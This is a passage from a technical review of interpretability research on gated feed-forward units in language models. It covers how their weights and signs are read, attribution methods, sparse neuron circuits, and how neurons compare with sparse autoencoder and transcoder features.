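Attention heads use this vector as an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of a head's attention regardless of its meaning. A head with nothing useful to contribute can attend to the sink and add little to the stream. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token normally gets 89% of the attention in the third layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel* overwrote input coordinate 894 of that token, and the share fell to about 46% at values of −7.5 or below. But the share stayed near 89% at every value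 above −2.5, including the values this coordinate has on ordinary tokens, so other input coordinates must also help maintain the sink.

Being the first token is arguably a feature, and unit 1417 of LLaMA-3.2-1B represents it cleanly, which is some evidence that this unit is aligned with a feature. But it is only one of 8,192 units in its layer, and most hidden units never produce values this extreme. Determining whether those units carry separate features requires studies of ordinary neurons.

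*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also shows, using models trained from scratch, that extreme values are an avoidable by-product of the architecture. The third column gives the percentage of attention heads with a sink.

| Version of the 7B model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest residual activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, standard design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Plain GELU layers | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
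| Linear feed-forward layers | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Elementwise function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gates on the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Training a SwiGLU model with extra normalization reduced its largest activation by 86% and slightly improved perplexity. The models with and without the extra normalization used the same feed-forward formula, so their hidden units were equally privileged by the formula test. Yu and colleagues' ablation showed that a trained model can depend heavily on an extreme unit, even though a model trained with a different normalization does equally well with much smaller activations.

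Plain GELU layers produced massive activations almost as large as SwiGLU's, but in the models that Yang and colleagues examined, the hidden units of plain feed-forward layers had no comparable spikes. Reordering the hidden units is the only change to a plain GELU layer's weights that preserves its output, yet treating spikes as the sign of a privileged basis would imply that plain layers privilege their hidden units less than SwiGLU layers do.

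## How should a gate weight, a value weight and their product be read?

Most SwiGLU units never produce extreme values, so understanding one means working out what it does on ordinary text. Its output depends on the signs of both g·x and v·x.

### The four sign combinations

The table shows a SwiGLU unit's activation for several pairs of readings. The last column gives the activation of a bilinear unit with the same weights.

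| Gate reading | Value reading | Swish of the gate reading | SwiGLU activation | Bilinear activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.78 | 12 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.78 | −12 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 | −3 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 | 3 |
| −8 | 3 | −0.003 | −0.008 | −24 |
| −8 | −3 | −0.003 | 0.008 | 24 |

When the gate is open, the value reading sets the sign of the activation. A slightly negative gate reading reverses that sign and keeps the activation small. This reversal is strongest at a gate reading of −1.28, where Swish reaches its minimum of −0.28 (GELU's minimum is −0.17). At −8 the gate is shut, and the unit writes almost nothing.

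One unit can therefore handle two opposite cases. Suppose g detects that a verb comes next, v is positive for a plural subject and negative for a singular one, and p raises the score of "are" and lowers that of "is". When the gate is open, the unit promotes "are" after plural subjects and "is" after singular ones. A ReLU layer would need two units to do this.

Researchers often study a unit by listing the texts on which its activation is most positive. For this unit, the list would contain only texts with plural subjects. But v and p can change sign together without affecting the layer's output, so in an equivalent copy of the model the list would contain only texts with singular subjects.

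Listing the most negative activations as well isn't always enough. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that collects a unit's strongest examples separately for each sign combination. They ran OLMo-7B, a SwiGLU model, on about 20 million tokens of its training data. In unit 9634 of the last layer, for example, the output weights point toward the token "again", while g and v both point away from it.

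| Gate reading | Value reading | Share of tokens | Most extreme activation | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| negative | negative | 17.3% | 1.58 | "again" is the next token or a plausible one |
| either | positive | 15.0% | 3.48 | no obvious pattern |

The examples involving "again" are the easiest to interpret, but their activations are too small to appear among the unit's extremes. "Again" is already a likely prediction in these examples, so the gate and value readings are both negative. Multiplying the slightly negative Swish output by the negative value reading gives a small positive activation, which makes "again" even more likely. Swish never goes below −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 requires a value reading of at least 5.7 in magnitude, which means v responds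 strongly even though the activation is small.

The weights alone would not have predicted how often each combination occurs. The cosine between g and v is 0.72, so random inputs would give the two readings the same sign about 75% of the time, but on real text they had opposite signs for at least 68% of tokens.

### Classifying units by their weights

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classify every unit from its weights, which takes less than a minute per model. They sort units into six classes using the cosine between v and p and the absolute cosine between g and p, and count either as high if its magnitude is above 0.5. The last column of the table combines their counts for the 352,256 units of OLMo-7B, including units whose g and v lack the relation found in the class's prototype.

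| Class | cos(v, p) | cos(g, p), ignoring sign | Effect when the gate is open | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | high, positive | high | adds more of the direction it detects | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | high, positive | low | strengthens v's direction if g's condition holds | 34.7% |
| Depletion | high, negative | high | removes the direction it detects | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | high, negative | low | weakens v's direction if g's condition holds | 3.5% |
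| Proportional change | low | high | writes along g's direction, with the amount and sign set by v·x | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | low | low | writes a direction that neither g nor v reads | 54.6% |

To illustrate conditional enrichment, they describe a unit whose v and p both represent the prediction "review", while g represents the prediction of a verb. When the model predicts a verb, the unit makes "review" more likely if it was already likely and less likely if it was already unlikely.

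The study covers 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, the median cosine between v and p is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all units fall outside the orthogonal output class, and about half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment units. In the last layers, the units outside that class are often proportional change or depletion units.

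Where these units appear varies between models. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment units make up 68% of the first layer and almost none of the next layers, then become more common again in the middle. In one middle layer of OLMo-1B, 17% of units are conditional depletion units. The order is also different in GPT-2, an ungated model, where units resembling depletion units appear mostly in earlier layers.

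Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early enrichment units add related facts to a concept, such as information about Dublin when the stream represents Ireland, and that the late depletion units remove information the next prediction doesn't need. They did not test this by removing units.

The 0.5 threshold is far above chance, since two random vectors with 4,096 entries have a typical cosine of about 0.016. But at a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of p's squared length lies along v, so even an "enrichment" unit may write mostly in other directions. The classes also have no natural gaps between them. Many orthogonal output units belong to a cluster that leans towards conditional enrichment, and the plots show no separate cluster where both cosines are zero.

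A high cosine between v and p shows that training coordinates a unit's input and output, but not that the unit's direction is a feature. For example, a layer that amplified everything it read by the same factor could use units along any set of perpendicular directions, each with v = p.

### Double checking

The cosine between g and v is close to zero for most units in these models, so most units lack the alignment that Fishman and colleagues linked to extreme activations. Nearly perpendicular weights can still detect the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. For example, g = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with u = (1, 1), the vector that represents the concept.

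The perpendicular pair picks out inputs more precisely. If g and v were both (1, 0), an open gate would give a positive activation for every input with x₁ > 0, which is half the plane. With the perpendicular pair, an open gate gives a positive activation only when x₁ and x₂ are both positive, which is a quarter of the plane.

However, the unit isn't silent when only the gate's check succeeds. For x = (2, −1), the gate is open and the value reading is negative, so the unit subtracts p. The bilinear version of this unit makes the comparison explicit:

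x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The unit compares the input's component along u with its component along (1, −1). Unit 8607 in layer 25 of OLMo-7B may work this way. All three of its weight vectors relate to cities, and it activates on "Paris". Gerstner and Schütze think that if the component along v doesn't indicate that the text is about a city, the unit promotes related alternatives, since "Paris" can also mean the French government.

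Shabalin and Piotrowski apply the same idea when they split each neuron into two features. At high activation, one feature responds to inputs along g + v and writes p. The other responds to inputs along the difference of g and v, which is g − v when the gate is open, and writes −p. The length of v is arbitrary in SwiGLU, so g and v should be divided by their lengths before being combined, which makes the two directions perpendicular.

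### Six units in detail

Gerstner and Schütze studied one unit of each class in OLMo-7B by comparing its weights with the vocabulary and examining its strongest activations. In the table, 28.4737 means unit 4737 of layer 28, counting from zero.

| Unit | Class | cos(g, v) | cos(g, p) | cos(v, p) | Token promoted | Strongest positive and negative activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | enrichment | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.71 | review | 13.75, −2.25 |
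| 28.9766 | conditional enrichment | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.60 | well | 18.63, −3.66 |
| 31.9634 | depletion | −0.72 | 0.72 | −0.85 | again | 5.12, −3.48 |
| 29.10900 | conditional depletion | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.58 | these | 12.79, −2.18 |
| 30.10972 | proportional change | −0.45 | 0.58 | −0.42 | when | 2.67, −6.14 |
| 29.4180 | orthogonal output | −0.03 | −0.41 | 0.07 | there | 14.41, −2.31 |

The enrichment units are the simplest. For example, unit 28.9766 is most active on "Oh" just before ", well", where both readings indicate that "well" is likely. The conditional depletion unit, 29.10900, promotes "these" when the model doesn't yet predict it but does predict words such as "nowadays", presumably because "these days" would also fit. The orthogonal output unit promotes "there" after "here or". Its readings respond to words such as "here" and "therein", so its input and output are related in meaning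 although their cosines are low.

Unit 31.9634 is the "again" unit described above with the signs of all its activations reversed. Its strongest activation is 5.12 here and −5.12 in GLUScope, because the two papers use opposite signs for its v and p. Neither version is wrong, but a reader who compared only the activations might think they were different units.

Two of the class labels are sensitive to the exact threshold. The absolute cosine between g and p is 0.5048 for the enrichment unit and 0.4992 for the conditional depletion unit, so raising the threshold slightly would change the first label and lowering it slightly would change the second.

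The last column also suggests that units don't always use both signs equally. In four of the six units, the weaker sign's strongest activation is less than a fifth of the stronger sign's. Gerstner and Schütze add that the stronger sign is often easier to interpret. A gated unit can carry two opposed meanings, but an analyst shouldn't assume it does.

These six units are also an unusually favorable sample. They were chosen from the 1,729 units (about 0.5% of the total) that promote or suppress a specific set of tokens especially clearly, and all six are in the last four layers. The paper acknowledges that its readings may not apply to earlier layers or to units with several meanings.

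### What units do when their gates are closed

The class names describe what a unit does when its gate is open, but gates are usually closed. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) found that between 62% and 83% of gate readings in ten gated models were zero or negative. In the middle layers, between 53% and 91% of units were what the paper calls strengthening units, which write at least slightly along the direction that v reads. When its gate is slightly negative, such a unit subtracts a little of that direction instead of adding to it.

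Each unit has a small effect, but averaged over all directions, the units of the next gated layer together subtract 15% to 46% of whatever an earlier layer has added to the stream. Directions vary widely, and the layer amplifies between a fifth and a third of them. A conditional enrichment unit may therefore strengthen a concept on the few tokens that open its gate and weaken it slightly on many others. Using GLUScope's data, Gerstner and Schütze found that the OLMo-7B units with the highest cosines between v and p also tend to have gates that are open less often.

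Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested whether negative gate outputs cause a layer to subtract what the previous layer wrote. They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually setting all negative gate outputs to zero. The subtraction fell from 34% to about zero, while it stayed at 32% in a control run with unchanged Swish gates. The modified model's loss was 0.165 higher than the control's, but small models trained from scratch without negative gate outputs had about the same loss as ordinary ones. A trained model can therefore depend on this effect even if a different model could do without it.

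Some of these small outputs have a more specific role. The earlier experiment in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* left open whether the damage was merely a general disturbance. The paper also compares removing the negative side of its selected neurons with a control ablation that raised perplexity equally. It reports that the control did more harm on benchmarks unrelated to grammar, while the selected neurons mattered more for syntax, which makes a purely general disturbance unlikely.

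### Reading the factors or their product

Sometimes g and v have a clear structure that is harder to see in their product. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition, where useful features are waves of particular frequencies, and measured how strongly each unit concentrates on a single frequency. In one training run, the average was 0.36 for gate readings, 0.37 for value readings and 0.22 for their products, compared with 0.44 for the units of a plain feed-forward layer.

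The paper concludes that the gated layer's weights keep their wave structure, but that this structure is rotated so that it no longer lines up with individual units. But trigonometry may explain part of the drop in alignment. Multiplying waves of frequencies k and l gives waves of frequencies k + l and k − l, so even when the gate and value are each a single wave, their product has two frequencies. Such a unit would score badly for alignment with single waves, although its function is simple to describe.

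A single factor can also be too complicated for one description. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a unit's gate weights into several parts, each associated with a group of tokens. For one unit in Gemma-2-2B, these parts include words about time, negation and code for graphical interfaces. A list of the top tokens for g would mix these topics. The paper tests each part's description with 40 matching sentences and 40 neutral ones, all written by another model. For the parts the paper presents, the matching sentences gave higher peak activations.

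### How attribution methods divide the credit

Researchers also want to trace a unit's activation back to the earlier parts of the model that caused it. A common method multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. For a linear function, these scores add up to the output. But for a product ab, the gradient with respect to a is b, and the gradient with respect to b is a. Each factor therefore gets a score of ab, and the total is twice the output.

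The half rule divides both gradients by two, so each factor gets half of the product. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for gated layers. It also replaces Swish by fixing the sigmoid s(g·x) at its value for the current input, which makes the unit a constant times (g·x)(v·x).

The unit from earlier sections has x = (1, 2), g = (0, 1) and v = (1, 1). Its gate reading is 2, its value reading is 3 and its activation is 5.28, so the half rule gives each reading 2.64. The gate reading depends only on x₂, so x₂ gets all of that reading's 2.64. The value reading is x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 2, so x₁ gets 0.88 and x₂ gets 1.76. In total, x₁ gets 0.88 and x₂ gets 4.40, which add up to 5.28. With the ordinary gradient of SwiGLU, the scores would add up to 11.83.

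Splitting the credit equally between the two factors makes sense when both are compared with zero. Neither factor produces any output without the other, so whichever we add second appears to produce the whole output. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor half the credit.

The rule is less suitable for comparing two inputs. If the gate reading is 2 for both but the value reading changes from −3 to 3, the activation changes by 10.57, entirely because of the value reading. Multiplying the change in the value reading by half its gradient gives only 5.28. The rule also assigns little credit to a shut gate. If the gate reading is −8 and the value reading is 3, each gets a score of about −0.004, although a gate reading of 4 would have given an activation of 11.78. Finding out what a gate prevents requires changing its reading and rerunning the model.

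### A procedure for reading a unit

The findings above suggest a procedure for SwiGLU and GeGLU units:

1. Choose a sign and a scale. Flip v and p together if necessary so that the cosine between g and v is positive, then divide v by its length and multiply p by the same number. If g and v are nearly perpendicular, small weight changes can reverse this choice of sign, so when comparing fine-tuned models it is safer to match the sign of v to the base model's.
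2. Examine g, v and p together. Compute all three cosines and find the tokens at both ends of v and p. For g, the tokens at the positive end matter most, but check what makes the gate slightly negative too. Then look at the directions g + v and g − v, after scaling g and v to the same length.
3. Sort examples by sign combination and record how often each combination occurs. Include some typical examples as well as the strongest, because an interpretation that fits only the top 16 texts may not describe what the unit usually does.
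4. Test the interpretation by intervention. Set the unit's activation to zero, or to its average, for one sign combination at a time, and check whether the expected predictions change.

If the proposed interpretation of unit 9634 is right, removing its activations when its gate and value readings are both negative should make "again" less likely after "once". If it didn't, the examples would show that the unit responds to such contexts but not that it affects the prediction. The intervention should target one unit, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that removing the negative gate outputs from every layer at once breaks pretrained models.

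In a bilinear unit, g and v are interchangeable and neither reading acts as a gate. The activation is positive when the readings have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, and a large negative reading matters as much as a large positive one. The four groups of examples are worth separating because texts that make both readings positive may have little in common with texts that make both negative, even though they have the same effect. But flipping the signs of both g and v swaps these two groups without changing the activation, so an analyst can't call one of them the unit's normal case.

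The six classes also reduce to three, depending on whether p lies along both input vectors, one of them or neither. Conditional enrichment, conditional depletion and proportional change become one class because they differ only in signs and in which vector is labeled the gate.

In a bilinear layer, the half rule can be applied without holding a sigmoid fixed. It is also the only fixed split that doesn't depend on which factor is called the gate. If the gate received 60% of the credit, for example, swapping g and v would change the scores.

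## Are single neurons in SwiGLU language models useful units of explanation?

Examining neurons one at a time is worthwhile only if a manageable number of them account for a given behavior and people can describe what most of those neurons do. Studies of SwiGLU and GeGLU models support the first condition fairly well and the second only partly.

### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, in which Arora and colleagues applied the half rule to gated layers, measures how many neurons a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. The sentences follow four templates, and each is paired with a changed version that needs the other verb form.

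| Template | Sentence and verb | Changed sentence and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents / are | The parent / is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers / like | The athlete that the manager / likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like / does | The athletes that the managers like / do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars / have | The secretary near the cars / has |

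A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. Arora and colleagues measured the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron affects this difference, counting a neuron separately at each token position. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs.

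The test replaces some activations with their averages over the dataset, which removes what they contribute to a particular sentence. Let m be the average logit difference. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) ÷ (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

Completeness uses the same formula, except that its first term is m with only the circuit removed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0 with nothing intact, 3.6 with only the circuit intact, and 0.4 with only the circuit removed. Then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

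The main experiments compared the hidden activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a SwiGLU model, with the coordinates of its feed-forward layers' outputs and with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and their dictionaries had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

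Arora and colleagues first estimated effects with integrated gradients, which averages a component's gradient over several steps between its activations on the changed and original sentences. Circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of layer outputs, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

Another method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It uses the half rule and fixed sigmoids from the previous section, and also holds the attention weights and the divisor in each normalization step fixed. It then computes one gradient and multiplies it by the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences. Without the half rule, an early neuron acting through three later gated layers would get eight times its proper credit. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is less than 0.05%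 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the share is even smaller if each token position is counted separately.

The same comparison on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which have GELU gates, gave similar results. In the smaller model, hidden activations again produced circuits about 100 times smaller than layer outputs did, and came close to the SAE features. Increasing the SAE dictionary from 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference.

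These sentences are an easy case because agreement depends mainly on one property of one noun, and the test sentences share the templates used to find the circuit. Neurons still did well when Arora and colleagues ranked them without the changed sentences, but they otherwise used the same sentences. So the 200 neurons may be only part of what the model uses for agreement in ordinary prose.

### How the size of a circuit depends on the method

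Switching from integrated gradients to RelP changed the size of the circuit found in the same model. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows that the rule for counting contributions can matter even more. Contributions to a logit can be positive or negative, and many cancel. If the positive contributions add up to 8 and the negative ones to −7, a component that contributes 0.9 supplies 90% of the net value of 1, but only 6% of the total absolute value of 15. Oskin found that one prediction depended on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when counting absolute values, but only dozens when counting signed values.

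He also tested sufficiency directly. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, he kept eight components at the position where the model makes its prediction and set every other neuron and attention channel there to zero. The model still predicted the same token, which never happened in 115 trials with eight random components. In twelve models trained by others, the sufficient sets contained 2 to 16 components. These numbers aren't comparable with the 200 neurons above, because Oskin left all other token positions intact, and attention can copy information already computed there.

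Arora and colleagues use attribution only to choose the neurons, then measure the circuit by intervening on the original model. A poor attribution method can make their circuits too large, but it can't make a bad circuit score well on the held-out sentences. The claim that neurons are as sparse as SAE features is less secure, because a better attribution method for SAE features could again make SAE circuits sparser than neuron circuits.

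Evidence for RelP outside the agreement task is also limited. Arora and colleagues call it the best attribution method on a public benchmark for locating circuits, but on Llama 3.1 its average error of 0.08 is the same as that of an older gradient method. The benchmark also scores whole feed-forward layers and attention heads instead of neurons.

### Is a privileged basis the reason?

Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden activations give smaller circuits than layer outputs because the elementwise nonlinearity gives the hidden vector a privileged basis, which the layer output lacks. Their appendix F describes how hidden activations and layer outputs differ but doesn't test this explanation. Attribution scores are more spread out for hidden activations, with more extreme values. Since circuits are built from the highest-scoring units first, a few units with large scores can account for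 much of the total effect. High-scoring neurons also occur throughout the model, whereas high-scoring output coordinates are concentrated in the last two layers.

Layer outputs and hidden activations differ in more than their basis. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden vector has 14,336 entries and a layer output has 4,096. Each output coordinate also sums contributions from thousands of neurons, and some of those contributions cancel.

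Researchers could separate these explanations by applying a random rotation to the hidden vector and reversing it before the output projection. They would then use the same attribution method to search for circuits among the rotated coordinates. No study appears to have done this for a SwiGLU language model.

The difference in dimension alone probably doesn't explain the hundredfold gap. Suppose one neuron carries the whole difference between two sentences. After a random rotation, its effect is divided among all the coordinates in proportion to the squares of random normal numbers. The largest 6,400 or so of the 14,336 shares would then account for 90% of the effect. In a vector with 4,096 entries, about 1,800 would. So if neither basis were special, the wider vector should need more coordinates, not fewer. Cancellation in the layer outputs might still explain part of the gap.

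Even a clear advantage over rotated coordinates wouldn't prove that training aligned features with neurons. The products in an untrained SwiGLU layer already have heavier tails than their rotated versions, as the kurtosis calculations for random weights showed. Attribution scores in such a layer might also be more concentrated in the original basis. The experiment would therefore need to repeat the comparison in a model with random weights as a second control.

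### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues studied whether neurons correspond to steps of reasoning, which agreement circuits don't reveal. They posed 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. Arora and colleagues selected 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Texas, Dallas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin". An earlier study had found the same categories in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons.

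They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, at least one multiplier changed the model's top prediction in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activations of the neurons for the general idea of a state didn't change the top prediction.

The automatic description of one neuron in layer 23 refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples by varying only this neuron's activation, between zero and twice its normal value. A single hidden unit can therefore have a consistent and specific effect on a step of reasoning.

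The evidence for the circuit as a whole is weaker. The 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and the researchers chose them by hand, knowing which categories to expect. They also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit at many positions. They chose the steering strength separately for each group. Steering random groups of high-scoring neurons at the same strengths would show how often such changes look meaningful by chance.

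In a more systematic test, Arora and colleagues had the model solve 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99, and searched for neurons whose attribution scores depend on the last digit of the sum. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problem whose sum ends in a given digit gets a higher score than one whose sum doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. For every digit, at least one neuron had an AUROC above 0.9, and the best neuron for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999.

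A search through many neurons will find some high AUROC values by luck, so Arora and colleagues repeated the search with remainders other than the last digit. For divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the AUROC stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6. The neurons therefore track a property specific to base-10 arithmetic.

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide causal evidence, which attribution alone does not, for a related set of neurons. Previous work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found learned features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

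### Automatic descriptions

The descriptions in the Dallas experiment came from a database covering every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, presented in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The idea goes back to OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which reported using GPT-4 to write and score explanations for every neuron in GPT-2, an ungated model.

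For each neuron, a language model writes 20 candidate descriptions based on texts that activate it strongly. A second model, the simulator, uses each description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The database keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions. It lists positive and negative activations separately, which suits SwiGLU neurons. Choi and colleagues say that their descriptions score as well as a human expert's on automated metrics.

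A good score means a description predicts where the neuron is active. It doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the model's output, and a description based on general text can miss what matters in a particular task. The neuron that almost perfectly separates sums ending in 1 has a description about the word "and" before lists. The description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017 and 1797, but only a reader who already suspected the neuron's role would recognize this as a clue.

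The agreement circuits have the same problem. Arora and colleagues found that the strongest examples for one neuron in layer 17 contain plural nouns in several languages, but its automatic description refers to words for qualities or categories. Another neuron responds with one sign to plural subjects in English and with the other, less clearly, to Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". A vague label therefore doesn't prove that a neuron lacks a clear role, but without good labels an analyst can't tell which of hundreds of neurons matter or why. Arora and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose grouping neurons and improving the descriptions.

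### Neurons compared with SAE features

Researchers turned to learned features because many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that learned features scored as more interpretable than neurons in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). But learned features also have drawbacks. The same paper estimates that one public collection of sparse autoencoders for two Gemma models would need tens of millions of explanations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found many features in feed-forward layers that were easier to interpret than neurons, but also many that were never active. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the features were active enough to interpret.

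*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with SAE features on a standard set of SAE tests. It also tested transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In the table, probing measures how accurately simple classifiers can detect a concept from a few features or neurons. Absorption measures how much a simple concept, such as words starting with S, gets split among several features, so lower is better. The results are for one middle layer of each model.

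| Units | Probing, Gemma-2-2B | Probing, Llama-3.1-8B | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| Transcoder features | 0.854 | not tested | 0.025 | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| All neurons, random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

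Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer little advantage over neurons. In their manual review, people found units for recognizable concepts about equally easily in both. However, some of these tests reveal little, because a model with random weights (the last row) also does well on them. Its probing score is only 0.03 to 0.04 below that of the trained neurons, and above that of the version that keeps ten neurons per token. Its absorption is also near zero, so the trained neurons' good absorption score isn't evidence of learned structure.

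The tests may also underrate SwiGLU neurons. They count a neuron as active only if its activation is positive, so the scores could depend on the arbitrary signs of the value and output weights.

Another test shows that probing can be misleading. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons and transcoder features that detect 1,500 particular two-word phrases. The best neurons separated texts with and without a given phrase very well, with a mean AUROC of 0.988. But in the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly, the transcoder feature was active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never was. A neuron can correlate with a concept in a test set without representing it. The transcoder features were clearly better for these rare, specific phrases.

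For other concepts, the answer depends on how active the neuron is. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a unit's examples have enough in common to distinguish them from another unit's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the examples that activated them most strongly, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range of activations. A neuron may therefore have one clear meaning when it is most active and several others at moderate activations, which are far more common.

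When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them is specific to red. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do isolate the color, so the useful unit of explanation here is a small group of neurons.

### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

Transcoders also provide some of the best evidence that single neurons matter, because a transcoder can learn any directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders, calling a learned feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7. The table gives some results for a layer two thirds of the way through each model.

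| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features make up a rising share of the dictionary in the Gemma models partly because the number of neurons grows while the transcoders stay the same size. In early layers, neuron features account for almost none of the activations.

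Neuron features are also much more reproducible than other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. In transcoders with about a million features, 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder of the pair. These included about 91% of the neuron features and roughly 1% of the others. The number of matched features is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer counting each sign separately.

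However, this doesn't prove that the neurons are meaningful. A transcoder is trained to imitate a layer's function, and the function of a SwiGLU or GeGLU layer almost always determines its hidden units. A good enough imitation could therefore recover the neurons even if none of them represented anything a person would recognize. The result supports privilege in the sense of identifiability, but it is only indirect evidence for alignment. It also extends Shi and Fu's recovery of gates from random inputs to the inputs a layer receives on real text.

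The number of transcoder features that match neurons also depends on how the transcoder is trained. In some transcoders, features that don't match neurons stay close to their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features along neuron directions instead, the share with an input direction close to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy. Whether a transcoder's features align with neurons or with other directions may therefore partly reflect their starting directions.

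A second test compares how the transcoder's output and the original layer's output change in response to small changes in the input. It scores the match by cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the layer tested, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and the remaining features alone scored only 0.05. Most learned features therefore help to predict the layer's output without reproducing how the layer computes it.

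Neurons also did better than transcoders when Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the feed-forward layers with simplified versions. Keeping only the most active neurons changed the model's predictions less, even though it reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately. But this was true only after they trained a linear correction to the simplified layers, partly to match the original model's predictions. Standard transcoder training doesn't include that objective, so the comparison favors the neurons.

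### Would the neurons of a ReLU or bilinear model be easier to interpret?

Arora and colleagues speculate that the switch to gated layers helped models represent more features while keeping circuits sparse. Testing this would require training ReLU, SwiGLU and bilinear language models in the same way, then measuring their neurons in the same way. No published study appears to have done this.

Existing comparisons of matched models measure performance, not how interpretable the neurons are. *Training nGPT* (2026) trained models of up to 30 billion parameters with SwiGLU and with a squared ReLU, and the difference in training loss grew with model size and reached 1%. Shazeer's experiments compared ReLU, SwiGLU and bilinear layers, but also only on performance. The small modular-addition models in *Sparsity Moves Computation* come closer to a test of interpretability, although their gated neurons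 may have scored worse than plain ones only because they multiply two waves.

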